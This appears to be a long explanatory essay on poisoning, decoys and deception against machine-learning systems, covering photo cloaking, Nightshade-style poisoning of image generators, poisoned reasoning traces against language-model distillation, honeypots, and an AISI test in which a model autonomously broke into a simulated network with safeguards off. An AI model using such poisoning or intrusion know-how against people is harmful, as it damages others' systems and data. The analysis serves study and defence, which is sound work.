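When the tracker used the same extractor as Fawkes, it misidentified the user every time. Protection fell when the extractors differed. The researchers restored it to at least 95% by using a stand-in trained to resist small changes, because alterations that mislead such a model tend to mislead others too. They saw the same effect on three commercial services, using photos of one of the researchers:

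| Service | Protection with an ordinary stand-in | Protection with a resistant stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

Protection depended on how many people were in the tracker's database, as in the example with Alice and Bob. In one test, it was 68% when the database held only two people and above 99% when it held more than six. The changes were also easier to see than these tests suggested. *Oriole* (2021) applied Fawkes to 54 high-resolution photos and found obvious differences from the originals.

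Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) replied in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a tracker could defeat Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, in two ways.

The photo-altering tools are public, so a tracker that knows about them can run them itself. In one study, researchers altered celebrities' photos with each tool and trained a recogniser to treat the altered and original versions as the same face. An ordinary recogniser had error rates of 55 to 77% on protected users and 8% on unprotected ones. The recogniser trained on both versions did no worse on protected users than on anyone else. Another program detected 99.8% of altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered.

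A tracker that knows nothing about the tools can defeat them by waiting for better recognisers. The version of Fawkes released in April 2021 completely defeated the recogniser it was designed against, but failed against MagFace, released a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model OpenAI released the same month as LowKey.

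Updating the tool did not help people who had used the old one. The second version had completely defeated one recogniser, but when half of a user's photos carried the first version's changes and half carried the second's, that recogniser made errors only 6% of the time. A single unaltered photo could also greatly weaken the protection. Shan and colleagues had reported more than 80% protection with half the photos unaltered, but this relied on an additional fake identity.

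The reply used tidy collections of celebrity photos and protected one person at a time, which may have made the tracker's task easier. But its main tests assumed that the user had altered every photo, and few people control every picture of themselves. A tracker could also use only photos posted before the first of these tools appeared.

### Altered artwork and image generators

Artists face forgers, who adapt an existing image generator to one artist's style using a handful of pictures, and companies, which train general models on millions or billions of images from the web. Glaze, a 2023 tool from a team that included several of Fawkes's designers, is meant to stop forgers. It alters a picture so that the generator's encoder, which compresses images into numbers, represents it as a picture in a different style.

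Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools on ten artists' work. They asked people to choose between an imitation made from protected art and one made from unprotected art. If people chose each imitation half the time, the protection had made no visible difference.

Figures from Glaze's designers implied that people would choose the imitation of protected art at most 10% of the time. Hönig and colleagues got 30% by using a different standard training script, without trying to remove the protection. Cleaning the pictures with ordinary image tools raised the median above 40% for all three protections. The judges were paid online workers rather than artists. Most artists were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. But the workers may be a fair stand-in for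 customers, who decide whether a forger can take an artist's business.

The Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Pictures already online kept the older protection.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the companies instead. It makes small changes to a picture of a car, for example, so that it still looks like a car to people but has the features of a cow to a model. A model that trains on enough of these pictures will draw a cow when someone asks for a car. The attack needs relatively few pictures because even a huge collection contains relatively few of most things. In a collection of 600 million images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 images.

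In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, 100 altered pictures of a concept made the model draw the wrong thing 85% of the time, and 200 did so 96% of the time. The damage also spread to related words, for example from "dog" to "puppy".

The figure of 100 may not apply to larger training sets, because it comes from updating an existing model with only 50,000 other images. In a test on a model trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed was about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. About 0.1% of the 600 million images relate to dragons. If the 2% held at that scale, poisoning "dragon" would take about 12,500 altered pictures. A film studio or a large group of artists could manage that, but one illustrator probably could not.

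Shan and colleagues tried several general filters for suspicious data. One compared each picture with its caption and caught only 47% of the altered pictures, and removing those reduced the attack's success by less than 4%. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector on pictures they had altered with the public tools. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. LightShed then estimates the alteration and subtracts it from the picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to how regular the alterations are, which makes them easy to separate from the picture underneath.

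By 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works. The LightShed team presents its work as a reason to build better protections and hopes to help artists do so.

A forger may not need a specialised tool to remove an image's protection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that ordinary image-editing models could remove six kinds of protection, including watermarks and defences against deepfakes. These models outperformed the specialised tools in the comparison, including LightShed, and newer, larger ones were generally more effective. The researchers also tried to design protections that would resist their method, but the editing model still removed them.

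### Altered answers and distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that sells access to a language model may want to stop competitors from copying it this way. The most useful outputs for copying are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before its answer. As the defender, the company has to spoil these traces as training data while still giving customers correct answers.

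*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states this as two conditions:

Student's accuracy with normal traces − student's accuracy with altered traces > δ

Teacher's normal accuracy − teacher's accuracy with altered traces ≤ ε

In these conditions, δ is a large loss the company wants to impose on the copier, and ε is a small loss the company will accept for itself.

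Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, alter the traces as the teacher writes them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random according to probabilities. Their method changes the probability of each possible token *x*:

New probability of *x* ∝ *p*(*x*) × exp(λ × Δ(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the teacher's usual probability for token *x*, and Δ(*x*) estimates how much worse a stand-in student would do at a chosen task after learning from that token. A larger λ makes the traces more harmful to students but less like the teacher's normal writing.

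Suppose a harmless token has a probability of 60% and a harmful one has 40%, with Δ at −1 for the first and 1 for the second. If λ is 0.5, the harmful token's probability rises to about 64%. If it had started at 0.1%, it would rise only to about 0.27%, so the teacher rarely writes something it would normally avoid.

Savani and colleagues used different models for the stand-in student and the real one, so the method did not depend on guessing the student exactly. The teacher could stay 70% accurate while its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

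Customers care about more than accuracy. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could produce a correct answer after reasoning that switched languages halfway through. A customer checking the reasoning would notice the switch, and so would a copier. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore accounts for the chance of detection and alters only a few influential parts of each trace. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the teacher's traces afterwards to avoid interfering with the teacher itself, and reports that this worked against students with up to 32 billion parameters.

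Most tests of these defences assumed that the student learns equally from every trace. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) let the student adapt. The student's best response is to multiply each trace's weight by exp(η × *v*), where *v* measures how useful the trace is for training and η reflects how selective the student is. For example, if half the traces have *v* = 1 and half have *v* = 0, a student with η = 2 gives the useful ones about 88% of the total weight. Some useless traces were easy to recognise, such as one that repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

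Against the strongest defences, adaptive students reached accuracies roughly 50% higher than ordinary students (for example, 30% instead of 20%). This probably underestimates what a copier could do, because the students only reweighted traces they already had and did not request new ones or rewrite any. Allouah and colleagues also proposed a faster defence that combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student. On a set of school maths problems, its time overhead was about 1.6×, compared with 2.9× for the leading defence, and the gap in protection between the two defences narrowed considerably once students could adapt.

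Other tests from 2026 also favour the copier, though not all of them:

- *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small student on poisoned traces and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training rewards its successes. As the title indicates, the defences broke easily.
- *JudgeStealer* (2026) copied a model's ability to judge other models' answers. A defence that altered the original's outputs reduced accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.007 in tests with one small model.
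- *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changed the style of the traces, and the student still did badly after an older paraphrasing program had reworded them. The paper treats a strong language model that rewrites the traces as the more realistic threat.

A company could instead show only summaries of the traces, as several already do. But Allouah and colleagues found that even non-adaptive students learned something useful from commercial models' summaries.

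### The advantage of adapting last

In all three cases, the defender has to act first and cannot undo the action. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this by comparing two games. In a static game, the user publishes altered photos, the tracker trains a model on them, and the game ends. In a dynamic game, which is closer to reality, the user publishes new photos each round and the tracker keeps all the old ones. An alteration then has to fool every recogniser built for as long as the user's face remains recognisable, which may be ten years or more. Each new recogniser only has to beat the alterations the tracker has already collected.

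Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore say there is no arms race. Once the tracker has a recogniser that beats the old alterations, it can ignore any photo with a newer one.

In the camouflage game, the defender gained by committing first to a mixture of paint and decoys, but the adversary knew only the proportions, not which countermeasure it would meet next. A published photo reveals the defender's choice, so the adversary can try one method after another on that photo. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera can instead move second, choosing the disguise after the recogniser is in service.

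Suppose publishing some photos is worth 50 points to Alice. An adversary will try to identify her from them once this year and once next year, and she loses 100 points each time it succeeds. It will always succeed if the photos are unprotected. Protection works 90% of the time this year, but the adversary will store the photos and use a model next year that defeats it completely.

| Alice's choice | Score counting this year only | Score counting both years |
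|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Publish protected photos | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 10 − 100 = −60 |
| Publish unprotected photos | 50 − 100 = −50 | 50 − 200 = −150 |

If Alice looks only at this year's 90%, she will publish protected photos, although she would do better over two years by publishing nothing. If she was going to publish anyway, the protection saves her 90 points, all of them in the first year. The tool therefore helps people who would have posted their photos anyway, but harms people who post only because they trust it.

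The better model may not arrive on time. If the probability that it does is *q*, and protection otherwise still works 90% of the time, Alice's expected cost next year is 100*q* + 10(1 − *q*), and her total score is:

50 − 10 − (10 + 90*q*) = 30 − 90*q*

She should publish only if *q* is below 1/3. She can't estimate *q* from a 90% success rate measured today, because *q* depends on how fast recognition is improving and whether the adversary keeps its data.

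### When poisoning still pays

Poisoning is most useful when the defender needs protection only for a short time. In the red-star example from the Modern War Institute, if the classifier misses the unmarked vehicles for the first week of the war, retraining that fixes the problem in the second week may not matter much. The classifier's builders may not notice the trick beforehand, because they have too many images to check each one.

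An army can also keep its method secret, whereas Fawkes and Nightshade have to be public for ordinary people to use them. Secrecy would stop an adversary from making its own altered examples to train on, but it would not protect against one that waits for a better model.

Delaying an adversary may help a company protecting a language model more than it helps someone protecting their face. A ten-year-old photo can still identify its subject, but a model's answers become less valuable to copiers as better models appear. If poisoned traces set a competitor back by six months, the company might have released a stronger model by then. It has to weigh this benefit against slower responses and stranger reasoning for its own customers.

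Nightshade's designers aim instead to raise the cost of training on pictures without permission. MediaNama (2024) reported that they expect companies to find ways around the tool eventually. Ben Zhao, one of the designers, told Scientific American that slower or costlier training could in theory encourage companies to pay for licences.

Whether poisoning pictures leads a developer to license them depends on the cheapest way to avoid the damage. The first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train. Suppose a developer can license the pictures it wants for $100,000, or take them for free with a 25% chance that poison ruins a $600,000 training run. The expected loss from taking them is $150,000, so the developer buys the licence. But if a cleaning program can remove the poison for $30,000, the developer takes the pictures. The poison cannot add more to the developer's costs than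 the price of removing it, however harmful it is.

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because they would then leave the altered pictures out of their training data, which is what the artists wanted. This holds if the poison is easy to detect but hard to remove. LightShed weakens the argument because it can both detect and remove the poison, so a developer can clean an altered picture and train on it anyway.

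## Decoys and false signals while the algorithm is in use

A defender that cannot reach an adversary's training data can still control part of what the finished algorithm observes. It can put nets over its trucks or set out dummy ones. Unlike someone who has published an altered photo, it can change these measures the next day. An intruder in a computer network also relies on observations that the defender partly controls, such as which machines seem to hold valuable files.

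### Hiding real trucks and showing false ones

When a detector raises an alarm at a site, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a real truck is there:

P(truck | alarm) = P(truck) × P(alarm | truck) / P(alarm)

Hiding a truck lowers P(alarm | truck). Decoys cause alarms at sites without trucks, which raises P(alarm).

Suppose that 20 of 100 sites have a truck (the numbers are invented). The detector raises an alarm for 90% of exposed trucks and 5% of empty sites. Nets reduce the 90% to 30%, and a decoy sets off the alarm as often as an exposed truck. If the detector's owners know all these figures, including the number of decoys, they should draw these conclusions:

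| Defence | Average number of alarms | Chance of a truck at an alarm | Chance of a truck without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 82% | 3% |
| Nets on every truck | 10 | 60% | 16% |
| 20 decoys | 39 | 46% | 3% |
| Nets and 20 decoys | 27 | 22% | 19% |

The average probability over all 100 sites is still 20% in every row. A defender therefore cannot make owners who know these figures overestimate the number of trucks. The defender can only make the alarms less informative, and using nets and decoys together does this best. With both, an alarm raises the chance of a truck from 20% to only 22%.

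One more decoy should change the owners' estimate only slightly. With *n* decoys and no nets, an average of 18 alarms come from real trucks, so:

P(truck | alarm) = 18 / (22 + 0.85*n*)

The first decoy lowers this probability from 81.8% to 78.8%, and the twentieth lowers it from 47.2% to 46.2%.

A small shift in probability can still matter if it changes the adversary's decision. Suppose a missile costs the adversary half as much as destroying a truck is worth to it, so it fires only when the chance of a truck is above 50%. With 16 decoys the chance is 50.6%, so the adversary fires at every alarm. Adding one more decoy lowers the chance to 49.4%, and the adversary holds its fire.

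An adversary that doesn't know about the 20 decoys still thinks each alarm has an 82% chance of being a truck, so it fires at all 39. It wastes 21 missiles but destroys 18 trucks. A defender with enough decoys may therefore prefer the adversary to know about them, unless the adversary has too few missiles to fire at every alarm. The secret may not last anyway, because seeing 39 alarms instead of the expected 22 would suggest to the adversary that something had changed.

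The decoys also have to fool any other sensors. Suppose a thermal camera detects heat from 90% of the trucks that set off an alarm, but only 30% of the decoys and empty sites that do. If the camera detects heat after an alarm, the chance of a truck goes back up from 46% to 72%, so the adversary fires again.

### Shaping an intruder's beliefs about where the detectors are

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) models an adversary who is already inside a computer network. An attack graph shows which weaknesses the intruder can exploit from each point. The defender places a limited number of detectors, then leaves for a random length of time. The intruder tries to reach a critical asset before the defender returns, without passing a detector.

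If the intruder makes λ moves per hour on average and the defender returns at an average rate of λ_D times per hour, the intruder has time for at least *n* moves with probability:

P(at least *n* moves) = (λ / (λ + λ_D))ⁿ

In the simulations, λ was 2 and λ_D was 1. An intruder therefore had a 44% chance of completing an unguarded two-step route and a 13% chance of completing a five-step one.

Kouam and Rass compare three kinds of intruder. The first sees exactly where the detectors are. The second treats every possible location as equally likely because the defender has hidden the detectors successfully. The third has seen false signs that the defender planted, such as deliberate leaks or misleading configuration files. The defender doesn't know exactly what the third intruder believes, so it simulates the intruder's choice of route under many possible beliefs, as in adversarial risk analysis.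 It then picks the detector placement that gives the intruder the lowest average chance of success.

They prove that this placement does at least as well as the best placement against an intruder that sees the detectors. This is easy to achieve, because an intruder with wrong beliefs can't do better than one that knows the truth. They also prove that the placement can do better when a small change in belief would make the intruder switch routes.

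For example, suppose the defender has one detector and there are two short routes, B and C. The intruder has time to complete either one with probability 0.8. If it can see the detector, it takes the other route and succeeds 80% of the time. Now suppose that the defender secretly puts the detector on B and plants signs that it is on C. If the intruder puts the chance of a detector at 20% on B and 30% on C, it expects to succeed 64% of the time on B and 56% on C. It takes B and the detector catches it. (The paper's own small example has the intruder take the route it thinks more likely to have a detector, but exchanging the two routes fixes this.)

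If the intruder had those two percentages reversed, it would take C and succeed 80% of the time. The defender therefore needs to know quite precisely what its false signs will lead the intruder to believe, and the proof assumes it does. Estimating those beliefs from the intruder's actions is an inverse filtering problem.

Kouam and Rass also consider only fixed placements. In this example, a defender that chose between B and C at random would limit the intruder to 40% whatever the intruder believed, as long as the intruder couldn't see which was chosen. Planting false signs is better only if the intruder acts on them more than half the time.

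The researchers simulated the game on attack graphs of two robots and a practice cloud application with deliberate vulnerabilities. In the MiR100, a warehouse robot, one component lay on so many attack routes that the best detector placement was the same whatever the intruder believed, so false signs gained nothing. The cloud application had four largely independent lines of attack, and the best placement did depend on the intruder's beliefs. With five well-placed detectors, the intruder succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the defender guarded the shortest paths. That difference shows the value of good detector placement rather than of deception. The simulated detectors also never missed an intruder that passed them.

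### When each side has a different picture of the game

A hypergame is a game in which the two sides may disagree about what game they are playing. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study a fleet of 15 surveillance drones and five "honey drones" that serve as bait. An attacker on the ground tries to disable drones by flooding them with data. It chooses targets by the strength of their radio signals, without knowing which drones are bait. The honey drones attract it by transmitting more strongly than the others, but the stronger signal uses more battery power.

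The defender scores each possible signal strength as follows:

Score = (1 − *g*) × (expected utility given its beliefs about the attacker) + *g* × (a worst-case value)

Here *g* is the defender's uncertainty, which falls as the honey drones report more attacks:

*g* = exp(−λ × number of alerts)

If λ were 0.1, ten alerts would reduce *g* from 1 to 0.37. The score is similar to the one used in the restricted Nash response in poker, which also balances a model of the opponent against the worst case. However, *g* depends on how many alerts the defender has received, not on whether its predictions were correct. An attacker could therefore make many harmless attacks on the honey drones to increase the defender's confidence in a false model of the attacker, then switch methods.

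A learning program starts with the choices these scores recommend, instead of random ones, and improves them through practice. In 100 simulations of each scenario, Wan and colleagues' method achieved up to twice the mission performance of defences without honey drones.

Honey drones that used a fixed signal strength also did well, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the bait itself. Some of it may have come from detection, because a honey drone under attack reported which communication port the attacker was using, and the fleet then changed the ports on its real drones. The simulated attacker chose targets only by signal strength, though it could adapt the strengths it targeted. A real attacker might recognise a honey drone by the way it flew.

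### Comparing what deception costs each side

Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, argue that defenders should judge a deception by how much effort it costs each side, rather than by how realistic it is or how many attacks it detects. They propose a deception exchange rate:

Exchange rate = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *B*ᵢ / (defender's total cost)

*B*ᵢ is the effort that attacker *i* wastes, and *w*ᵢ is how much that attacker matters to the defender. Effort combines the time spent in the decoy, the number of commands, the number of visits and the complexity of any tools the attacker uploads. The defender's cost includes equipment, AI computing, staff time and risk.

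Researchers measured how much computing a defender needs to run a honeypot that imitates a Linux server. An existing program called Cowrie answers most commands, and a language model answers the ones Cowrie can't handle. The researchers reduced the defender's computing from about 13,100 tokens per session to 4,900, mainly by sending fewer commands to the model. They did not measure how much of real attackers' resources the honeypot used up.

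In their worked example, an attacker types 18 commands over two visits. This gives an effort score of about 0.29 and a defender's cost of about 0.6, for an exchange rate of about 0.5. Each score is relative to the largest value in the sample and depends on weights the evaluator chose, so the rate does not mean the defender spent twice as much as the attacker. It is useful only for ranking systems under the same weights.

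Automated attackers make even that ranking doubtful. The formula scores an hour of waiting the same for a skilled person as for a program, although an attacker may lose almost nothing when a program waits. A honeypot could therefore improve its exchange rate by delaying attackers who are barely affected by the delay.

The measurements are more informative about how believable a decoy is. One model's responses passed automatic plausibility checks 97% of the time when tested alone, but only about 57% of the time in the working honeypot, where Cowrie had already handled the easy commands. Some models also printed their reasoning, such as "The user wants to...", which no Linux server would do. Filters and stricter instructions raised the pass rate from about 57% to about 100% on a set of 13 commands. These checks catch only obvious mistakes, so a careful attacker might still notice something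 wrong.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues also want each returning attacker to find the files and back doors it left on its last visit, because an ordinary honeypot that resets itself reveals the deception. They have designed this feature but not yet tested it in the new system.

### Deterring an attacker that spends $168

An attack is worth continuing, in Cantelli-Forti and colleagues' account, as long as this is positive:

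*U* = *p* × *q* × *V* − *C*

*V* is the target's value to the attacker, *p* is the attacker's estimate of its chance of reaching the target, *q* is how genuine and useful it expects the target to be, from 0 to 1, and *C* is the cost of the attack. A decoy can raise *C* or lower *p* and *q*. A defender should keep *q* high to make the attacker waste effort, or lower it to make the attacker leave. The same choice arises with the dummy trucks, which waste an uninformed adversary's missiles but stop an informed one from firing.

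Raising *C* may achieve very little against an AI attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching.

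Suppose the target is worth $100,000 to the attacker and *p* × *q* is 0.5. The attack then has an expected profit of $49,832. A decoy that doubles the cost reduces this to $49,664. The defender would have to make the attack about 300 times as expensive to remove the profit through cost alone. An attacker that expected to gain only $250 from each network would be easier to deter, because doubling the cost to $336 would turn its profit into a loss. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues likewise expect raising costs to work best against opportunistic mass attackers, and decoys to be useful mainly for delaying determined attackers and gathering intelligence on them.

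Decoys can do much more if they also raise an alarm. Suppose a network has one real database and nine decoys that the attacker can't tell apart. An attacker that tries the databases one at a time needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the real one. Even if each attempt cost $168, the average total would be only $924. But if touching any decoy alerts the defender, the attacker has a 10% chance of reaching the real database unnoticed.

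An alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so staff who read their alerts the next morning might be too late. Delaying the intruder gives staff longer to respond. In Kouam and Rass's formula, with λ at 2 and λ_D at 1, lengthening the intruder's route from two steps to four reduces the chance of finishing it from 44% to 20%. If the defender never returns, λ_D is zero and the intruder always finishes, however long the route.

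The Zero Energy result is therefore weak evidence of how well these models would do against decoys and an alert security team. AISI acknowledges a similar limitation in its earlier test networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. There is some evidence that decoys can detect AI attackers on real networks. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues cite a honeypot study by Volkov and colleagues that recorded more than eight million attack attempts in three months and detected autonomous language-model agents.

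### Planning around observations that may be false

An attacker that expects decoys can check what it sees before acting on it. Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, in *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, propose a way for an agent to plan when others may be deceiving it. Their adversarial causal decision network is a diagram of what affects what, with three kinds of action for each participant:

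- An investigation observes part of the situation.
- An intervention changes part of the situation, along with anything that depends on it.
- Misinformation changes what others will observe when they investigate, while the situation itself stays the same.

One example is the party game Mafia, in which players have secret roles and vote to eliminate one another. Claiming to be the detective does not make a player the detective. An agent that had only learned that confident claims are usually true might believe a liar. An agent using the network would consider which roles give a player a reason to make that claim, and might also consider that an innocent player could be lying to protect the real detective.

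The agent chooses an action by searching through possible sequences of its own and its opponents' actions, keeping a separate record of what each participant has observed. It allows that each opponent may have its own aims, rather than assuming that opponents simply want to hurt it.

A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. Suppose an intruder finds a server that has a 50% chance of being a honeypot. Breaking into a real server is worth 100 points, and breaking into a honeypot costs 50, so attacking at once is worth 25 on average. The intruder can first spend 5 points on a test that a real server always passes and a honeypot passes with probability *f*. If it attacks only after a pass, its expected score is:

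0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × *f* × 50 − 5 = 45 − 25*f*

When *f* is 0.2, running the test raises the score from 25 to 40. When *f* is above 0.8, the intruder does better to skip the test. The intruder should therefore look for something the defender would find hard to fake. A defender can easily forge the date on a file but may struggle to imitate months of ordinary traffic from other machines.

This gives the deceived side a way to counter decoys, but it also gives the defender a reason to improve them. The intruder has to know which observations the defender can falsify, and it will waste effort if it guesses wrong. Checking also takes time, which helps a defender that is already looking for the intruder. If the intruder becomes suspicious enough, the defender can protect a real server by making it look like a honeypot.

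Fritzen and colleagues present a formal proposal with no experiments. They note that the search grows exponentially with the number of turns, so six possible actions per turn give about 60 million sequences over ten turns. They suggest either stopping the search early and estimating the value of the positions reached, or using the method only for broad decisions such as whether to bluff.

### Flaws that a capable system might keep

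Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting flaw in how it makes decisions. To count as an "Achilles heel", the flaw must be possible to introduce through design or training, persist, cause failures in unusual situations, and do little or no harm in ordinary ones.

One of Casper's examples is a game with two closed boxes. A predictor that reliably forecasts the agent's choice puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to take and $3 in the other. An agent that treats the contents as fixed, and thinks each arrangement equally likely, expects to gain $1 on average. It plays, loses $1, and repeats the mistake. An agent that chose at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee, would gain $1 on average.

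Casper supports the hypothesis mainly with arguments and thought experiments of this kind. The paper also cites a proof about a common type of reinforcement learner, which chooses actions by estimating their future rewards. In several problems where another party predicts the learner's choice, such learners either never settle on a policy or fail to learn the best one. The proof shows that one type of learning can produce the flaw, but not that a highly capable system would keep it.

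The decision model Jev is a more practical example. It made the same error on one reworded probability problem over repeated trials. It also often broke the same rule in other problems, so the flaw was not limited to unusual situations.

The hypothesis is also hard to disprove. It is only that capable systems can have such flaws, so one system without any would not refute it. For the same reason, a defender cannot infer from the hypothesis that a particular adversary's system has one. Unless the defender can influence how the system is trained, the defender has to find an existing flaw by testing, and the adversary may correct that flaw after its first use.

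## Choosing which countermeasures to build and when to use them

A defender that finds a flaw in an adversary's algorithm still has to decide whether to build a countermeasure that exploits it. Research and equipment cost money, and using the countermeasure once may show the adversary how to defeat it. Learning more about the adversary before building anything may be the cheapest step.

### What better information is worth

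In the original camouflage example, the defender gave probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a fixed classifier, a retrained one and one combined with other sensors. Camouflage then had the highest expected utility, 65. If the defender could find out which case it faced, it would use camouflage in the first, decoys in the second and restricted movement in the third. Before it knows the answer, it can expect to score:

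0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.1 × 50 = 75.5

The difference of 10.5 points is the value of perfect information. The defender should not pay more than that to find out.

Real intelligence is less reliable. Suppose an informant can say only whether the classifier is fixed, and is right with probability *r* in either case. If the informant says "fixed", the defender uses camouflage, as it would have done anyway. The informant is therefore useful only if the answer "not fixed" makes the defender switch to decoys. Allowing for wrong answers, the informant is worth:

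24.5 × *r* − 15

An informant who is right 80% of the time is worth 4.6 points, less than half the value of perfect information. One who is right less than about 61% of the time is worth nothing, because the defender would use camouflage whatever the informant said.

A defender's information also affects which countermeasures are worth building. Restricted movement needs no equipment, so a defender that owns only camouflage can still restrict movement when camouflage would fail. If it always knows which case it faces, it averages 74 points. Owning decoys as well raises the average to 75.5, a gain of only 1.5 points. A defender that never learns which case it faces, and keeps its original probabilities, gains nothing from owning decoys because it always uses camouflage. If that defender's probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 instead, decoys add 3.5 points.

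### Which idea to test first

A defender may have several ideas for a countermeasure and not know which will work until it tests them. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which each idea is a closed box. Opening a box costs money and reveals a payoff, and the searcher can finally keep only one payoff. The best method is:

1. Give each box a reservation value, the guaranteed payoff that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box.
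2. Open the box with the highest reservation value.
3. Stop when the best payoff found so far is higher than the reservation value of every closed box.

Suppose a test costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Success pays *R*, and failure pays nothing. The reservation value *z* is the value at which the cost of the test equals the expected improvement:

*c* = *p* × (*R* − *z*), so *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*

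For example, a defender is considering two new camouflage patterns, and each test costs 5:

| Pattern | Payoff if it works | Chance of working | Average payoff after the cost of the test | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 15 | 75 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |

Pattern A has the lower average, but the defender should test it first. If A works, the defender stops. If A fails, the defender tests B. The expected total is:

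−5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−5 + 0.5 × 60) = 35

If the defender tests B first and it works, testing A is still worthwhile because it raises the expected payoff from 60 to 63. The defender therefore always runs both tests, and the expected total is 34.

The reservation value depends only on the good outcomes. If pattern A still yielded 30 when it failed, its reservation value would remain 75. The rule therefore favours testing long shots early, since the defender can abandon them if they fail.

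In this example, the order matters less than the willingness to test both patterns. Testing only B gives an average of 25, compared with 34 or 35 for testing both. The order also made little difference in Weitzman's example of two ways to make a product cheaply, where the best order was worth 56.3 and the reverse order 55.9.

Weitzman lists several simplifications that matter for countermeasures. The model treats the boxes as independent, but two patterns that exploit the same weakness will probably fail together, so a failed test of one should make the defender expect less of the other. The searcher keeps only one payoff, although an army can use paint and decoys together. The search also has no deadline. Finally, the rule needs a list of boxes with known probabilities, which, as Phillips and Pohl objected, an intelligence agency may not have.

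### Comparing countermeasures

A single payoff combines several things that a defender may want to compare separately:

| Countermeasure | Main cost | What the defender needs to know | What makes it stop working | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted movement | Work left undone | Very little | Very little | Delays to the defender's own operations |
| Nets | Materials and time | Which sensors the adversary uses | A different sensor | Slower vehicles |
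| Decoys | One for each false target | How real vehicles look to those sensors | Confirmed examples to train on | Fire drawn towards people nearby |
| Tuned camouflage | Design and testing | The classifier, or a good stand-in | Retraining | Confusion among the defender's own classifiers |
| Poisoning | Early access to training data | Where the data come from and who checks them | Cleaning or replacing the data | Errors that the defender cannot control |

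The best evidence on cost and knowledge comes from RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The report examines how an enemy might hide a valuable vehicle from American image, radar and radio surveillance. In that scenario, the enemy is the defender and the US military is the adversary.

They began by measuring how much inside knowledge helps. They trained a simple classifier on a standard collection of small pictures and attacked it with altered images:

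| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the training data nor the design | 18% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Everything, including the trained model's parameters | 8% |

An attacker with no inside knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy by 55 points, and one with complete knowledge reduced it by 65. On these figures, a defender shouldn't spend much on stealing the adversary's model. But the test used one small model, and the researchers warn that results will vary. The attacker could also change the digital image directly, which a truck crew cannot do.

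In the next experiment, researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep, or laid them beside its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They knew everything about the three detection models they were trying to fool. The patterns reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests. In the field, they could prevent a model from correctly locating the Jeep at low altitude, but they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

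Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch. They add that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would let the detector spot the same moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on video. That calculation assumes each frame is independent, although a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

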